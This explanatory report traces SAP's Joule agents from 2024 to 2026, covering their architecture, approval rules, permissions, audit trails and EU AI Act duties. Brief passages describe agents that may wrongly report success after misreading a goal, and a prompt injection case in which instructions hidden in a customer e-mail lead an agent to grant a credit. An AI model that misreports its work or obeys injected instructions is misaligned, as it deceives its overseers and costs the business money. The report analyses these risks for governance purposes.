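# SAP's Joule Agents and the Move from Chat Assistant to Agentic Business Software, 2024 to 2025

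## What did SAP announce, and how did a chat assistant become a set of agents?

SAP is a German company whose software many large organisations use to run their daily business. Its main product is an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, in which a company records and runs its finance, purchasing, stock, production and personnel processes. The system records, for example, when a warehouse takes in a pallet, a clerk pays a supplier or a manager grants a pay rise. SAP's current ERP system is S/4HANA. The company also sells related products, including SuccessFactors for personnel, Ariba for purchasing and Concur for travel expenses. In September 2023 SAP introduced Joule, a generative AI assistant through which users ask questions and start tasks in SAP software. A year later it announced that Joule would gain AI agents able to carry out multi-step business processes, and during 2025 it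 made those agents central to its product strategy.

When SAP launched Joule, it said that almost 300 million people regularly worked with its cloud software and that its customers generated 87% of global commerce. The second figure reflects the size of SAP's customers, not the share of world trade that passes through its software.

Mistakes in ERP software do more harm than mistakes in a chat window. A person still has to believe a chatbot's wrong answer and act on it, whereas a payment posted in an ERP system leaves the bank account, and a changed salary enters the next payroll run. A single invoice also affects the supplier's balance, the cash forecast, the tax return and the annual accounts, so accountants may have to trace and reverse an error in several places, sometimes after the money has gone. Yet ERP work is an obvious candidate for automation because much of it is repetitive, follows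 written rules and is already recorded as structured data.

### Assistant, skill and agent

When an accountant types "which invoices are overdue?" into Joule, the assistant interprets the question, runs a skill and shows her a list. A skill is a single predefined action that Joule can perform on request. Some skills only look up information, while others change a record, for instance by filing a leave request. In both cases Joule stops after that action, and the user decides what to do next.

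Now suppose she asks Joule to work through all the overdue invoices. This job requires finding the open items, looking up how each customer has paid in the past, checking whether a dispute explains the delay, choosing between a gentle reminder and a firm one, and recording the outcome. A Joule agent is an AI system that pursues such a goal over several steps, choosing and using tools without a human instruction for each step. A skill does not choose its next step, but both may change the accounting records. SAP has built an agent for roughly this job, called the Accounts Receivable Agent. In July, SAP (2025) described it as able to find overdue receivables in different applications and follow up with customers according to their profiles and payment histories.

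SAP often presents a product at a conference months before anyone can use it. Selected customers may then try it in a beta version or in what SAP calls its Early Adopter Care programme. The product opens to all eligible customers only at general availability.

### Joule as a copilot, 2023 to mid-2024

Joule was not yet available when SAP announced it. SAP planned to add it to SuccessFactors and the SAP Start site later in 2023, and to the public-cloud edition of S/4HANA early in 2024. The company called it a "copilot", then the industry's word for an assistant that works beside a user. In SAP's example, a manufacturer asks for help understanding its sales, and Joule identifies the weak regions, links them to a supply-chain problem and offers possible fixes for the manufacturer to review. Joule already works across several systems in this example, but a person makes the decision and carries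 it out.

In June, at its annual Sapphire customer conference, SAP (2024) announced that Joule was now embedded in S/4HANA Cloud and several developer tools, and that Ariba and SAP Analytics Cloud would follow by the end of the year. It also planned to connect Joule with Microsoft's Copilot, so that users could reach each assistant from the other. In the product list for the same event, SAP said the assistant was for answering employees' questions about personnel policy, summarising a project's profitability and generating workflows from plain-language requests. Neither document mentions AI agents.

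Part of what SAP described as "embedded" in June 2024 was still in trial. In its highlights for the last quarter of that year, SAP reported that Joule had become generally available in the public-cloud edition of S/4HANA after an early-adopter programme in 2024.

### The first agents, October 2024

The change came on 8 October 2024 at TechEd, SAP's conference for developers. There SAP (2024) announced that it was adding several collaborating agents to Joule, each with expertise in one business function, which would divide a complex workflow among themselves and adjust their approach as they went. It showed two use cases:

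- In dispute management, agents would analyse and resolve cases such as incorrect or missing invoices, unapplied credits, and denied or duplicate payments.
- In financial accounting, agents would automate bill payments, invoice processing and ledger updates, and deal with inconsistencies along the way.

SAP also set a target for Joule as a whole to support 80% of the company's most-used business tasks. CRN's *SAP ‘Supercharging’ Joule AI Copilot With New Agent Capabilities* gave the end of 2024 as the expected date. The target is weak evidence about agents because a skill that displays a sales order would also count towards it, and SAP's release did not list the tasks.

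None of the agents was usable that day. Mitchell (2024), in *SAP Introduces AI Agents That Collaborate Across Business Functions*, noted that Joule still handled single tasks such as retrieving data and answering questions. SAP's press release gave no release date for the agents, but Cloud Wars, a site that follows cloud vendors, quoted an SAP text promising them for the fourth quarter of 2024. CRN reported that customers would not be able to build their own agents until early 2025.

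SAP was following its rivals. In September ServiceNow had announced agents for its own business platform, and Salesforce had unveiled Agentforce, a suite for building them. Salesforce had also given a livelier demonstration, in which an agent took a service call about returned goods and worked through the options for exchange, place and time. SAP's examples, spotting faulty invoices and posting ledger entries, looked more modest, and neither showed that the agents could handle the highly complex work SAP said they were for. But SAP's agents would run inside the systems that hold the invoices, and a finance department may benefit more from small ledger tasks done reliably than from an agent that handles calls impressively. SAP did not give a price, and it limited the new functions to cloud customers on its "RISE" and "GROW" contracts, which excluded the many companies that run SAP software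 on their own machines.

Constellation Research's *SAP's big plan at Sapphire 2025* (2025) reported that SAP offered a basic Joule package with unlimited use for navigation and information, premium plans charged per user per month, and a further set of functions billed by consumption. SAP eased the restriction to cloud customers only in 2026, when it opened a significant subset of its assistants and agents to systems on customers' own premises, according to Forrester's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026). IDM's *SAP Bets ERP Future On Agentic Workflows* explained that, to qualify, these customers must commit to moving most of their SAP systems to the cloud.

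### A catalogue of agents, 2025

By April, SAP (2025) was describing agents that check suppliers and contracts before a purchase order goes out, but it acknowledged that its customers were "just getting started" with the technology. SAP announced a large expansion at Sapphire in May. Its product guide for the event, *Business AI*, named twelve agents and gave a planned quarter for each.

| Business area | Agents | General availability planned for |
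|---|---|---|
| Sales and commerce | Quote Creation and Management; Catalog Optimization | Q2 2025 |
| Finance | Dispute Resolution; Accounts Receivable; an accruals agent built with the French company Mistral AI | Q3 2025 |
| Supply chain | Maintenance Planner; Shop Floor Supervisor; Field Service Dispatcher | Q4 2025 |
| Travel, expenses and sourcing | Meeting Location Planner; Expense Report Validation; Sourcing | Q4 2025 |
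| Personnel | Performance and Goals | Q4 2025 |

The Dispute Resolution Agent handles the same task as the first of the two TechEd use cases, and SAP now planned to make it generally available about a year after first showing that use case. According to the guide, the agent examines the disputed details and relevant records, proposes a solution, and acts once a person has approved it.

SAP sought to widen Joule's reach with technology from Perplexity and from WalkMe, a company it had bought. Perplexity runs a search service that answers questions from the web. SAP (2025) suggested that a user might ask how recent outside events could affect their company and receive a forecast that combined news with the company's own figures. WalkMe makes software that sits on top of other programs and guides people through them. SAP used it to design an "action bar" that would study what a user was doing,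 in SAP's applications or anyone else's, and offer help before the user asked.

The features customers could use on the day of the May announcement were more ordinary. Joule worked in eleven languages, could keep several conversations going at once, and could answer a business question with a chart. SAP planned to release the action bar in the third quarter. By July, the company reported that a first set of Joule Agents had reached customers, though it marked at least six of those it described, including the Accounts Receivable Agent, as beta or early-adopter releases.

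In October, at a new conference called SAP Connect, SAP introduced role-based assistants as a layer above the agents. Each is meant to support a person in a particular job by finding and directing the right agents. A People Manager Assistant, for example, would use a People Intelligence Agent that looks for anomalies in pay, and a Financial Planning Assistant would use a Cash Management Agent. The terms are confusing because Joule itself had been an "assistant" since 2023. A Joule Assistant in the new sense passes work to several Joule agents, and users reach it through Joule. In the example of the late payers, the accountant would turn to a finance assistant, which would bring in the receivables agent and perhaps the one for disputes.

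SAP's account of the event, *New Joule Agents and Embedded Intelligence Supercharge Business Returns Across the Enterprise*, called these assistants a "concept" and announced 14 new agents alongside them. In its guide to the autumn's products, SAP (2025) gave release dates for 13 agents covering finance, spending, supply chain, personnel, customer service and utilities. Only one, the Digital Service Agent for customer support, was generally available at once. Two were due by the end of 2025 and ten during 2026.

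At TechEd in Berlin in November, SAP (2025) presented agents for technical staff, including one that analyses how a company's processes run and where they lose time. The company also described orchestration in which Joule would interpret a request and combine assistants, agents and skills to meet it, without a predefined workflow. SAP planned to introduce this in the first half of 2026. It scheduled the custom agent builder in Joule Studio, its tool for customers and partners, for general availability in December 2025.

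In its review of the fourth quarter, SAP (2026) listed the builder as generally available, along with a Performance Preparation Agent, which gathers material for managers before they meet their staff. The agents for cash management, accruals, customs classification, production planning and engineering changes were in beta. "Deep research", which let Joule combine SAP data with web sources found by Perplexity, was also in beta.

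SAP's agent counts from these months are hard to compare because they measure different things. After Sapphire in May, SAP said it had announced "more than 40" agents, and it announced 14 more in October. In November, Philipp Herzig, SAP's chief technology officer, forecast in an article for SAP (2025) that the company would have delivered 40 agents by the end of the year, as part of 400 AI use cases and in addition to 2,100 skills. He did not say whether an agent in beta counted as delivered. The January review reported 350 AI features, including agents, and more than 2,400 skills. These headline figures do not show how many agents an ordinary customer could switch on at the end of 2025.

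### The Autonomous Enterprise, 2026

At Sapphire in May 2026, SAP grouped its agents and assistants under a new name, the Autonomous Enterprise. SAP (2026) described this as a world in which AI assistants and agents work together with people, and divided the offer into Joule Work, the SAP Autonomous Suite and the SAP Business AI Platform. Muhammad Alam, SAP's board member for products, now counted 224 agents and 51 assistants, according to SAPinsider, a publication for SAP's customers. SAP also promised RISE customers in their contracts that three assistants would be activated in their first year. On 6 October, Dotson (2026) reported in *SAP expands Joule into an agentic work layer* that SAP was making the Autonomous Enterprise architecture generally available that month, along with Joule Work, which lets users direct agents from outside any single application. Manoj Swaminathan, president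 and chief product officer of the Autonomous Suite, told Dotson that having agents and assistants does not make a customer autonomous overnight, and that people need to observe the agents and come to trust them before delegating whole processes. Forrester had already cautioned in its assessment of Sapphire that SAP's earlier general-availability dates covered capabilities that were ready to demonstrate but not ready for the largest companies.

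## How does a Joule agent carry out a business process?

A Joule agent combines a large language model, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, with software that runs the model repeatedly until a task is complete. The model produces text, so it cannot open an invoice or change a ledger by itself. Its text can include a request to use a tool, such as a search for a customer's recent payments. The software runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which then produces its next request.

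SAP's *AI Agents & Agent Builder*, a guide for people who design SAP systems, lists what the model uses. Its knowledge is business data and documents. Its memory holds earlier results so that the agent can keep track of a job partway through. Tools let it act, and a "recipe" sets out how the work should proceed.

### The plan-and-act cycle

A typical run goes as follows:

1. A request or an event starts the agent. A user may type a request into Joule, another program may call the agent, or a change in a business system may trigger it.
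2. The language model drafts a plan. It reads the request together with the recipe and splits the job into smaller tasks.
3. The agent locates the data it needs with the help of SAP Knowledge Graph, a map of how business records relate to one another.
4. The model picks a tool and fills in the details, such as a customer number. The tool may be an SAP interface, a Joule skill, a calculator or another agent.
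5. The software returns the tool's output to the model, which revises the plan if necessary. An empty search result, for example, may lead to a second search.
6. Once the model judges that it has reached the goal, the agent gives its answer. Depending on the task, it also proposes a change to the records or makes one.

Steps 3 to 5 may repeat many times. In SAP's description, the language model itself determines when the goal has been achieved, so if it misinterprets the goal, it may stop too early and report success. SAP's *Foundation Layer* describes the architecture the company is working towards. It says agents increasingly check their accuracy during a run as well as afterwards, but it does not explain how.

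SAP's *AI agents* divides the cycle into two parts. "Reason" covers planning and reflecting on results, while "Act" covers every use of a tool. "Act" includes consulting a human user, so a request for approval counts as a tool call.

### Finding the right records

An accountant knows that a payment belongs to an invoice and the invoice to an order. SAP's database records these links across tables with names like "EKKO", which holds purchase orders. SAP acknowledges that developers and language models can't understand such names without deep knowledge of its data. The scale adds to the difficulty. SAP bases the Knowledge Graph for S/4HANA on 452,000 tables, 80,000 views (predefined selections of data) and 7.3 million fields.

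The graph connects a business term such as "purchase order" with the tables that hold the data and the interfaces that give access to them. When a user asks for overdue orders, Joule uses the graph to find the right interface and filter, then builds the query. The usual alternative is searching for text that resembles the question. SAP argues that this often misses the relationships between records. In a billing dispute, for example, it might return a very similar invoice that belongs to someone else.

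SAP says the graph makes answers more accurate than those of a model working alone, but its architecture guide gives no figures for the improvement. The SAP slide deck *From Intent to Action With Joule Work & Knowledge Graph* (Luo and Dessai, 2026) includes an example in which a user asks about open purchase orders. Joule lists the five open orders when it has the graph, but offers to open the purchase order application when it doesn't.

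Even a perfect graph would not correct errors in the records, so if a clerk has booked a payment to the wrong customer, the agent will retrieve the incorrect booking. Many companies have also added their own fields to their SAP systems, and an agent needs definitions for them. SAP includes these additions as a layer of the graph, but still describes a complete graph for each customer as a long-term vision.

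### When a fixed sequence should replace free planning

SAP does not want agents to plan everything from scratch. Its rule is to apply "as much autonomy as necessary and as little as possible", and SAP distinguishes three levels:

| Level | SAP's example | What the language model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Single skill | Create a purchase order | Which skill fits the request, and what details to give it |
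| Chain of skills | Create a purchase order and confirm it to the supplier | Which skills to combine, and in what order |
| Full agent | Evaluate analytical data, or run automations across departments | The plan itself, which it revises as results arrive |

SAP sees no reason to use an expensive reasoning model for a routine order, just as people do not deliberate over how to open a cereal box. The argument borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, instinctive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. A fixed skill is faster and cheaper because the model does little beyond recognising the request. It also produces the same result from the same input, which matters in accounting, and a company can test it before using it.

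A fixed sequence only handles cases that somebody has foreseen. SAP's *Introducing Joule agents in Joule Studio* gives the example of a planner who wants to adjust tomorrow's deliveries in southern Germany if more than ten centimetres of snow falls. A developer could build a workflow for that request, but it would be of little use if a strike closed a port the following week. An agent that plans freely can combine the same tools in a new way, but the company pays for more calls to the model, waits longer and may see two similar cases handled differently.

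SAP also wants developers to be able to turn a good method that an agent finds for a recurring problem through free planning into a skill, which follows a fixed sequence. SAP says people would test and review such a skill before anyone used it, and could later reverse changes to it. This division of labour is sensible, but routine work still depends on the model's judgement because the model has to recognise which skill applies. If a user asks Joule to "cancel the order", meaning a sales order, and it picks a purchase order instead, the skill will cancel the wrong document.

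SAP does not use the word "agent" consistently for the top level of this scheme. SAP's *Joule Agents and Joule Assistants* reserves the term for work without a predetermined path, but Luo and Dessai define agents as automating "well-defined, multi-step enterprise workflows". SAP's template *Create Dispute Case*, published in April 2026, is closer to the second definition. Its agent has one skill and interprets a request, checks the details, opens a case in S/4HANA and returns the case number. A buyer can therefore infer little from the label alone about how freely a product plans.

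### How agents work together

SAP encourages developers to build task-specific agents, each with an explicit list of what it may do, and discourages all-powerful "superadmin" agents, according to Sudhakar Singh, chief AI security officer at SAP Labs India, in CIO&Leader's *How SAP Is Building AI Agents That Think and Act*. A short list of tools gives the model fewer chances to choose the wrong one.

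In SAP's designs, one agent then divides the work among others. In SAP's *Charting a New Frontier for Generative AI* (2024), Philipp Herzig described a collection agent that would plan how to settle a payment dispute and pass the steps to agents for e-mail, invoices and support cases. SAP's 2026 product range follows the same pattern. Its *Accounts Receivable Assistant* includes an orchestration agent that coordinates seven specialists, including one that creates dispute cases, one that recommends how to resolve them and one that matches payments to open items. For complex goals, SAP plans to have agents work on different parts in parallel and report back. It cautions that splitting a job is useful only when the results can be combined reliably and the benefit outweighs the extra coordination.

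Two open standards connect agents to tools and to other agents. A system that supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP) publishes a list of its tools, with the inputs each one needs and the output it returns, so an agent can use them without knowing how they work. Agent2Agent (A2A), which SAP adopted as part of its partnership with Google Cloud, links an agent to other agents. A manufacturer's agent might use MCP to look up a delivery date in its own warehouse system and A2A to ask a haulage company's agent why the lorry is late. The second agent would make its own plan and choose its own tools.

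SAP lists several practical limits. When Joule calls an outside agent directly, it can send only text, and the agent must answer within 60 seconds. Longer jobs must report back later through a separate notification. SAP's Agent Gateway, the central connection point for agents, does not yet support two-way communication with agents from other companies. A2A also does not guarantee that a system will process each request exactly once. If an agent asks for a credit, receives no reply and asks again, the accounting system must recognise the repeat or it may grant the credit twice.

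### Custom agents and the models behind them

In Joule Studio, a customer can build an agent largely by describing it. According to SAP's *Building Joule agents with Joule Studio*, the builder names the agent, states its goal, writes instructions, chooses a language model, connects tools through MCP and tests the agent in a simulator. SAP recommends this route for most cases. Programmers who need finer control can code an agent with other companies' frameworks and connect it to Joule through A2A. SAP's *What is Joule Studio and why is it needed?* suggests uses such as screening job applications, predicting equipment failures and detecting fraud. The building steps are the same for each, although mistakes would be far more harmful in some uses than in others. Techzine (2026) reported that SAP was also adding n8n, a tool for drawing workflows on screen.

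Customers have less choice over the agents that SAP supplies ready-made. In an FAQ dated January 2026, SAP stated that it selects the model behind each built-in AI feature, that customers cannot change it, and that SAP may replace it at any time within the terms of the contract. SAP can therefore move to a better model without any work by the customer, but a company that has tested an agent cannot assume that it will keep running on the same model.

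SAP has disclosed more about who supplies its models than about which model runs each agent. In mid-2025, its generative AI hub, which gives developers access to outside models, offered customers models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Nvidia. SAP also planned to use Nvidia's Nemotron models to improve the reasoning of Joule agents. The *Joule Agents* entry in the AI Agent Index, an independent catalogue, names no specific model and cites only SAP's statement that builders can select from the latest ones.

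In May 2026, SAP and Anthropic announced plans to make Anthropic's model Claude "a primary reasoning and agentic capability" for Joule and its agents. Techzine took this to mean one model among several, while Forrester called Claude the primary reasoning model and warned of concentration risk. If Forrester is right, a fault or price rise at Anthropic could affect agents in finance, purchasing and personnel at once.

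### A disputed invoice, step by step

Suppose a customer pays €9,500 of a €10,000 invoice and writes that it owes nothing more. The case is hypothetical, but the steps follow SAP's descriptions of its dispute agents.

First, an agent has to open a case. SAPinsider reported that in a demonstration at Sapphire in May 2025, Joule interpreted an e-mail about a dispute and generated a ticket from it. SAP's template for such cases requires the customer, the invoice, the amount, the currency and the reason. The model might make its first errors here, for example by recording €9,500 as the disputed amount when only €500 is in dispute, or by mistaking a complaint about a delivery charge for one about the price of the goods.

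Next, the Dispute Resolution Agent looks for the cause. According to SAP's *Dispute Resolution Agent*, it compares the invoice details with the contract terms and identifies mismatches. In Herzig's outline, an agent would also use the Knowledge Graph to collect the related orders, invoices and payments. If it retrieves an expired contract or misses a payment booked to another account, every later step will rely on the wrong evidence.

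Several things could explain a €500 gap. The first three explanations below are based on causes SAP named when it introduced the dispute use case in 2024. SAP's example of a remedy is a credit memo, which reduces what a customer owes. The other remedies are ordinary bookkeeping.

| Possible explanation | What the records would show | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice is wrong | The contract sets a price of €9,500 | Issue a credit memo for €500 |
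| The customer has an unused credit | An earlier credit of €500 is still open | Apply the existing credit |
| The customer paid another bill twice | A surplus of €500 from the second payment | Set the surplus against this invoice |
| The customer is mistaken | The contract supports the full €10,000 | Ask for the remaining €500 |

A wrong inference is hardest to spot here, because a new credit memo would bring the invoice's balance to zero in all four cases. If the customer had an unused credit but the agent concludes that the invoice was wrong, the new credit memo closes the dispute but leaves the old credit on the account, and the customer can deduct another €500 next month. The seller has lost €500, although the case is recorded as resolved in its books.

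The agent then presents its proposal. In the Sapphire demonstration, Joule suggested either cancelling the invoice or crediting the shipping fees, and showed the data and reasoning behind its advice. A person made the decision. Seeing the data and reasoning helps an accountant catch a misread contract, but it is less useful for spotting a missing record, since the agent can present only what it has found.

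After approval, the agent carries out the remedy, but it could still enter the wrong amount or send the request twice. The accounting system's confirmation proves only that it posted the credit memo, not that the customer was due one.

The agent's instructions can also bias its choice. SAP warns that an agent told to "resolve disputes faster" may put speed ahead of keeping customers. In this example, speed could also favour giving €500 away, because issuing a credit memo closes the case sooner than searching for the true cause. SAP's rule about autonomy suggests a fixed sequence as a safeguard, which would check for unused credits and double payments because every dispute of this kind needs both checks. The language model would then handle the work that is hard to write as rules, namely reading the customer's e-mail and interpreting the contract.

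## Who approves, records and answers for what an agent does?

In the disputed-invoice example, an accountant approves the credit memo before the agent posts it. SAP has sometimes presented this approval as a fixed rule. In FutureCIO's *SAP CTO*, a 2025 interview, Philipp Herzig said that humans remain in the loop and always have to make the final decision. "Human in the loop" means that the system stops at set points until an authorised person approves. Herzig attributed the rule to SAP's ethics policy, which is older than the agents. SAP (2022) already listed "Human Oversight and Determination" among its principles.

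Other SAP managers describe a looser rule. Sudhakar Singh, who has also served as SAP's head of responsible AI, told CIO&Leader that the riskier an agent's task, the less autonomy it must have, and that high-risk work would pause until an authorised user approved it. But in the same interview he described an agent that checks a supplier's invoice against the purchase order and the goods receipt, posts it for payment, and flags only exceptions, so no person makes the final decision on an invoice if the three documents agree. SAP's training material *Getting to Know Joule Agents* also teaches the looser rule, under which agents run processes autonomously but ask users to approve "significant actions", such as offering a discount to an unhappy customer.

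Each company therefore has to decide which actions are significant. Walter Sun, SAP's head of AI, suggested sorting them by amount. In Capgemini's *Driving business value with AI agents*, he described a hypothetical agent that approves reimbursements under $100 automatically, while those over $10,000 might need a manager's approval. He didn't say how to handle amounts in between. SAPinsider reported that SAP's Christian Karaschewitz sorted actions by type instead, telling the audience at Sapphire in May 2025 that an agent needs human approval before it e-mails a customer.

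Thresholds by amount are easy to enforce, but they cover only part of the risk. An agent that wrongly approves a thousand reimbursements of $90 costs the company $90,000 without triggering a review. Thresholds also don't apply to decisions that involve no amount, such as a poor performance rating. Sun accepts that personnel work needs close supervision. In SAP's *From Assistive AI to Agentic AI*, he wrote that the company had made ethics reviews mandatory for all agentic use cases, though he gave no example of a use case that SAP had changed or stopped as a result.

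### Does the reviewer really check?

A reviewer who receives 200 proposals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. Checking the disputed invoice properly means opening the contract, the customer's account and the earlier payments. Because the agent has supplied a plausible explanation, and most of its proposals may well be right, it is tempting to click "approve". Psychologists call this over-reliance on a machine's advice "automation bias". The EU's AI Act names this bias and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people supervising them to stay aware of it.

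None of these SAP accounts includes figures on how often reviewers reject a proposal or how many errors they miss. A company could estimate its own miss rate by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many its reviewers catch.

Careless approval could also weaken later checks. Singh told Shrikanth G, in *Governing agentic AI when machines begin to decide at scale*, that agents learn which actions people tend to approve, which gradually reduces the need for human intervention. Sun likewise expects companies to let agents do more as trust grows. That is reasonable as long as reviewers check actions before approving them. Otherwise, a high approval rate is weak evidence of the agent's accuracy, and the company may hand over more decisions because of it.

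### Identity and permissions

SAP's fullest account of these controls is a compliance brief for Joule agents dated 17 June (SAP, 2026). SAP states that every agent has its own identity, which SAP manages centrally, instead of sharing a general system account. When an agent acts for a user, it receives some or all of that user's permissions, and never more. SAP calls this delegation. Karaschewitz had described it at Sapphire a year earlier, with separate rights to read and to change data.

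The system enforces these limits, so they do not depend on the language model following instructions. Agents also go through the same approval workflows as employees. If a company requires a manager's signature on purchases above €5,000, an agent's €6,000 order has to wait for that signature too.

Delegated permission is a strong safeguard against forbidden actions. If an accountant is not allowed to change salaries, her agent cannot change them either, even if the model misinterprets her request. But she is allowed to issue credit memos, so delegated permission will not stop her agent from issuing a wrong one.

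It is also only a partial defence against deception. A customer could hide instructions to the agent in an e-mail, a technique known as prompt injection. The agent still couldn't access the salaries, but it might grant the customer a credit. Singh includes injection prevention among SAP's guardrails but does not explain how it works.

Narrow permissions can cause mistakes. Singh acknowledges that unrestricted access to data can improve an agent's decisions but increases the security risk, and that an agent confined to one role may lack information it needs. In the disputed-invoice case, an agent whose user cannot see the customer's second account will not find the unused credit there.

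A user's permissions limit what an agent may do on that user's behalf, but SAP does not explain in the brief who decides what an agent may do when it starts without a user's request.

### What the audit trail records

The audit trail is the stored record of an agent's actions. SAP designed it to answer four questions:

- Who acted? The system logs each transaction under the identity of a specific agent.
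- What was the agent authorised to do? The record holds the permissions in force at that moment.
- What did it do? The log includes actions that the system blocked.
- On whose behalf did it act? The record names the user who delegated the task and the scope of the delegation.

The trail for the credit memo would show that a particular agent, working for a particular accountant and authorised to issue credit memos, posted one for €500. The customer already had an unused credit of €500, but an auditor would have to check the customer's account to discover that, because the trail would not include it.

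Singh has described more detailed logs that capture an agent's complete "decision tree" and that nobody can alter afterwards. These could help an auditor see which records the agent consulted and where it went wrong, but judging whether a decision was right takes evidence from outside the log. The trail is most useful once someone finds a mistake, because the company can then pull up every other credit memo the same agent posted. If the agent used a shared system account, the company could not easily tell its memos from the others.

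### Overriding and reversing an agent

In the brief, SAP names three models of human oversight and chooses between them through an ethics assessment of each deployment. It does not define them, but the terms have fairly settled meanings. Besides the human in the loop, there is the human on the loop, who monitors the agent as it acts and can step in, and the human in command, who decides whether and how to use the system. Only the "in the loop" model ensures that a person sees an action before it takes effect, so SAP's current policy is more permissive than Herzig's statement that humans always make the last decision.

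SAP also promises that users can review, override and reverse an agent's actions, and that they can always complete the task without AI. Singh adds that SAP limits how many steps an agent may repeat and how long it may run, which would stop an agent stuck in a loop.

A company can cancel a ledger entry with a second entry, but it cannot unsend an e-mail or simply take back a payment. Singh argues that companies should restrict or prohibit autonomous agents where nobody can undo the result. His example was medical procedures, but by the same reasoning companies should check a payment more strictly before sending it than they would a draft entry.

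### What outside researchers could find

SAP is the source for nearly everything above. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is more independent and documents 30 prominent agent products as of the end of 2025. The researchers read public documents and tried demonstrations where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved. They wrote "none found" where they could find no public information, so a company may have run tests it has not published. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and four sent substantive comments.

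The AI Agent Index rates autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to L5, where the user only observes. Its SAP entry gives L1 for designing an agent and L1 to L3 for the finished agent, which offers users many chances to steer it. Six other products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx, often run at L3 to L5 once deployed and may complete a task without any human involvement. SAP's rating fits its claim that its agents consult people, although the entry says only that the agent "seems to" ask for feedback regularly. The only emergency stop the entry records is the user's ability to decline an action, which does not help if the agent acts without asking.

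SAP's entry has large gaps on safety, but so do most of the others:

| Topic | SAP | The other 29 products |
|---|---|---|
| Results of internal safety tests | None found | 24 also disclosed none |
| Testing by outsiders | None found | No information for 22 |
| Containment, which keeps a faulty agent from doing wider damage | None found | 9 documented it |
| Guardrails | General descriptions without details | Nothing documented for 9 |
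| Programme for reporting security flaws | Yes | 17 also had one |

The index has eight fields on safety and evaluation, and six of them are empty in SAP's entry. One of the six is for known incidents, and it may be empty because there were none. The 13 business-software products in the index lacked information in 66% of these fields on average, or just over five of the eight, so SAP is typical of its group. Staufer and colleagues observe that such companies treat safety mainly as a matter of compliance and data security.

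The gap could still cause harm, and other companies have published more. The researchers found information in all eight fields for Anthropic's Claude Code. They also found safety documents covering the agent itself, not just the underlying model, for four products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

SAP has one form of outside assurance, a certificate under the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, which covers a company's processes for managing AI. The certificate does not measure how often the dispute agent picks the wrong remedy.

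### The isolated runtime and other additions in 2026

In Computer Weekly's *Sapphire 2026* (2026), SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, acknowledged that in 2025 the agent builder and the business data "were not really connected" and that governance was "completely independent". SAP responded by building a new platform.

In May 2026, SAP and the chip maker NVIDIA announced that this platform would include OpenShell, an open-source runtime, or software environment, in which AI agents operate. OpenShell isolates each agent, restricts which files and network connections it can use, and limits the damage if the agent's logic fails. For instance, it could block an agent from sending customer records to an unknown server. Boitano's *NVIDIA and SAP Bring Trust to Specialized Agents* describes OpenShell as the security layer for all SAP agents, including those that customers build themselves.

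As described, this addresses the containment gap in the index. In May, SAP's *Shaping the Future of Secure AI Agents* listed links to corporate identity systems and auditing functions among the areas that SAP engineers were still helping to develop. Both companies say that OpenShell checks whether an action can run safely, while SAP's Joule Studio runtime uses business roles and policies to check whether it should run at all. A wrong credit memo could pass both checks if the user has the right to issue it. Neither company included test results or an outside assessment in its announcement, so those gaps remain.

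*SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule to drive agentic AI* (Tredger, 2026) reports that SAP made the platform generally available in October 2026. The company was also adding a controlled entry point for agents from other suppliers. In *SAP advances its autonomous enterprise push with smarter, governed Joule agents* (Dotson, 2026), SAP's Ted Way says that "open protocols need governed doors". Joule agents can now start fixed workflows in n8n, which Way recommends when a process must follow the same steps in the same order every time.

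### Duties under the EU AI Act

Sun wrote for SAP that accountability must always rest with humans or legal entities, never with the AI. For companies operating in the EU, the AI Act partly determines which entity is accountable. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. SAP is normally the provider of its ready-made agents, and the customer is the deployer.

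The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. The provider must manage risks, control data quality, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and secure. It must also assess whether the system complies with the Act and register it in an EU database. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, have people with the necessary competence and authority supervise the system, monitor how it runs and keep its logs. An employer must also tell workers before it uses such a system on them. SAP can therefore supply an approval button, but the customer must assign a capable person to use it.

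Most agents that settle invoices between companies would fall outside the high-risk group. Agents for hiring and appraisal are different because their output can affect whether a person is hired, promoted or dismissed. The Act includes employment among its high-risk areas, and SAP's brief lists candidate screening and ranking, performance evaluation and task allocation as qualifying functions. SAP assesses its agents feature by feature. So far, most of those it has confirmed as high-risk are in SuccessFactors, and it expects to find more.

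Some features in these areas can avoid the label, for example if they only correct grammar or prepare information without determining the outcome. The Act does not allow this exception for systems that profile people. It may be hard to tell which features qualify. For example, the work of SAP's Performance Preparation Agent sounds like preparation, but the material it chooses for managers could influence the appraisal. SAP does not classify individual agents by name in the brief.

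A customer can also take on the provider's duties. For example, if it builds an agent in Joule Studio to screen job applications and puts it into service under its own name, it may be that agent's provider. SAP also warns that an otherwise exempt feature can become high-risk because of how a customer uses it in a regulated sector.

When SAP wrote the brief, the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. SAP told customers that the deadline stood even though the technical standards for compliance were not expected before the end of the year. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an EU amendment in force since 27 July postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Data-protection and employment law still apply in the meantime, but customers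 may use hiring agents for more than a year without the specific protections that the Act will require.

### Who pays for a wrong output?

Under SAP's AI Terms (SAP, 2024), the customer is responsible for much of the checking. Relying on an agent's output is the customer's own decision. The customer acknowledges that the output may be incorrect, biased or untruthful, and agrees to assess it before using it "for any purpose". The terms list ways to do this, including human review, oversight and correction.

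These terms are hard to apply to automatic approval. A company that lets an agent pay every reimbursement under $100 has chosen not to have a person look at each one. If a payment is wrong, SAP could argue that the customer failed to assess the output. The customer might reply that its thresholds and spot checks were an assessment, or that SAP sold the agent so that people would not have to review every case. The terms define output as generated "content" and do not address an agent that acts on its output before anyone has seen it.

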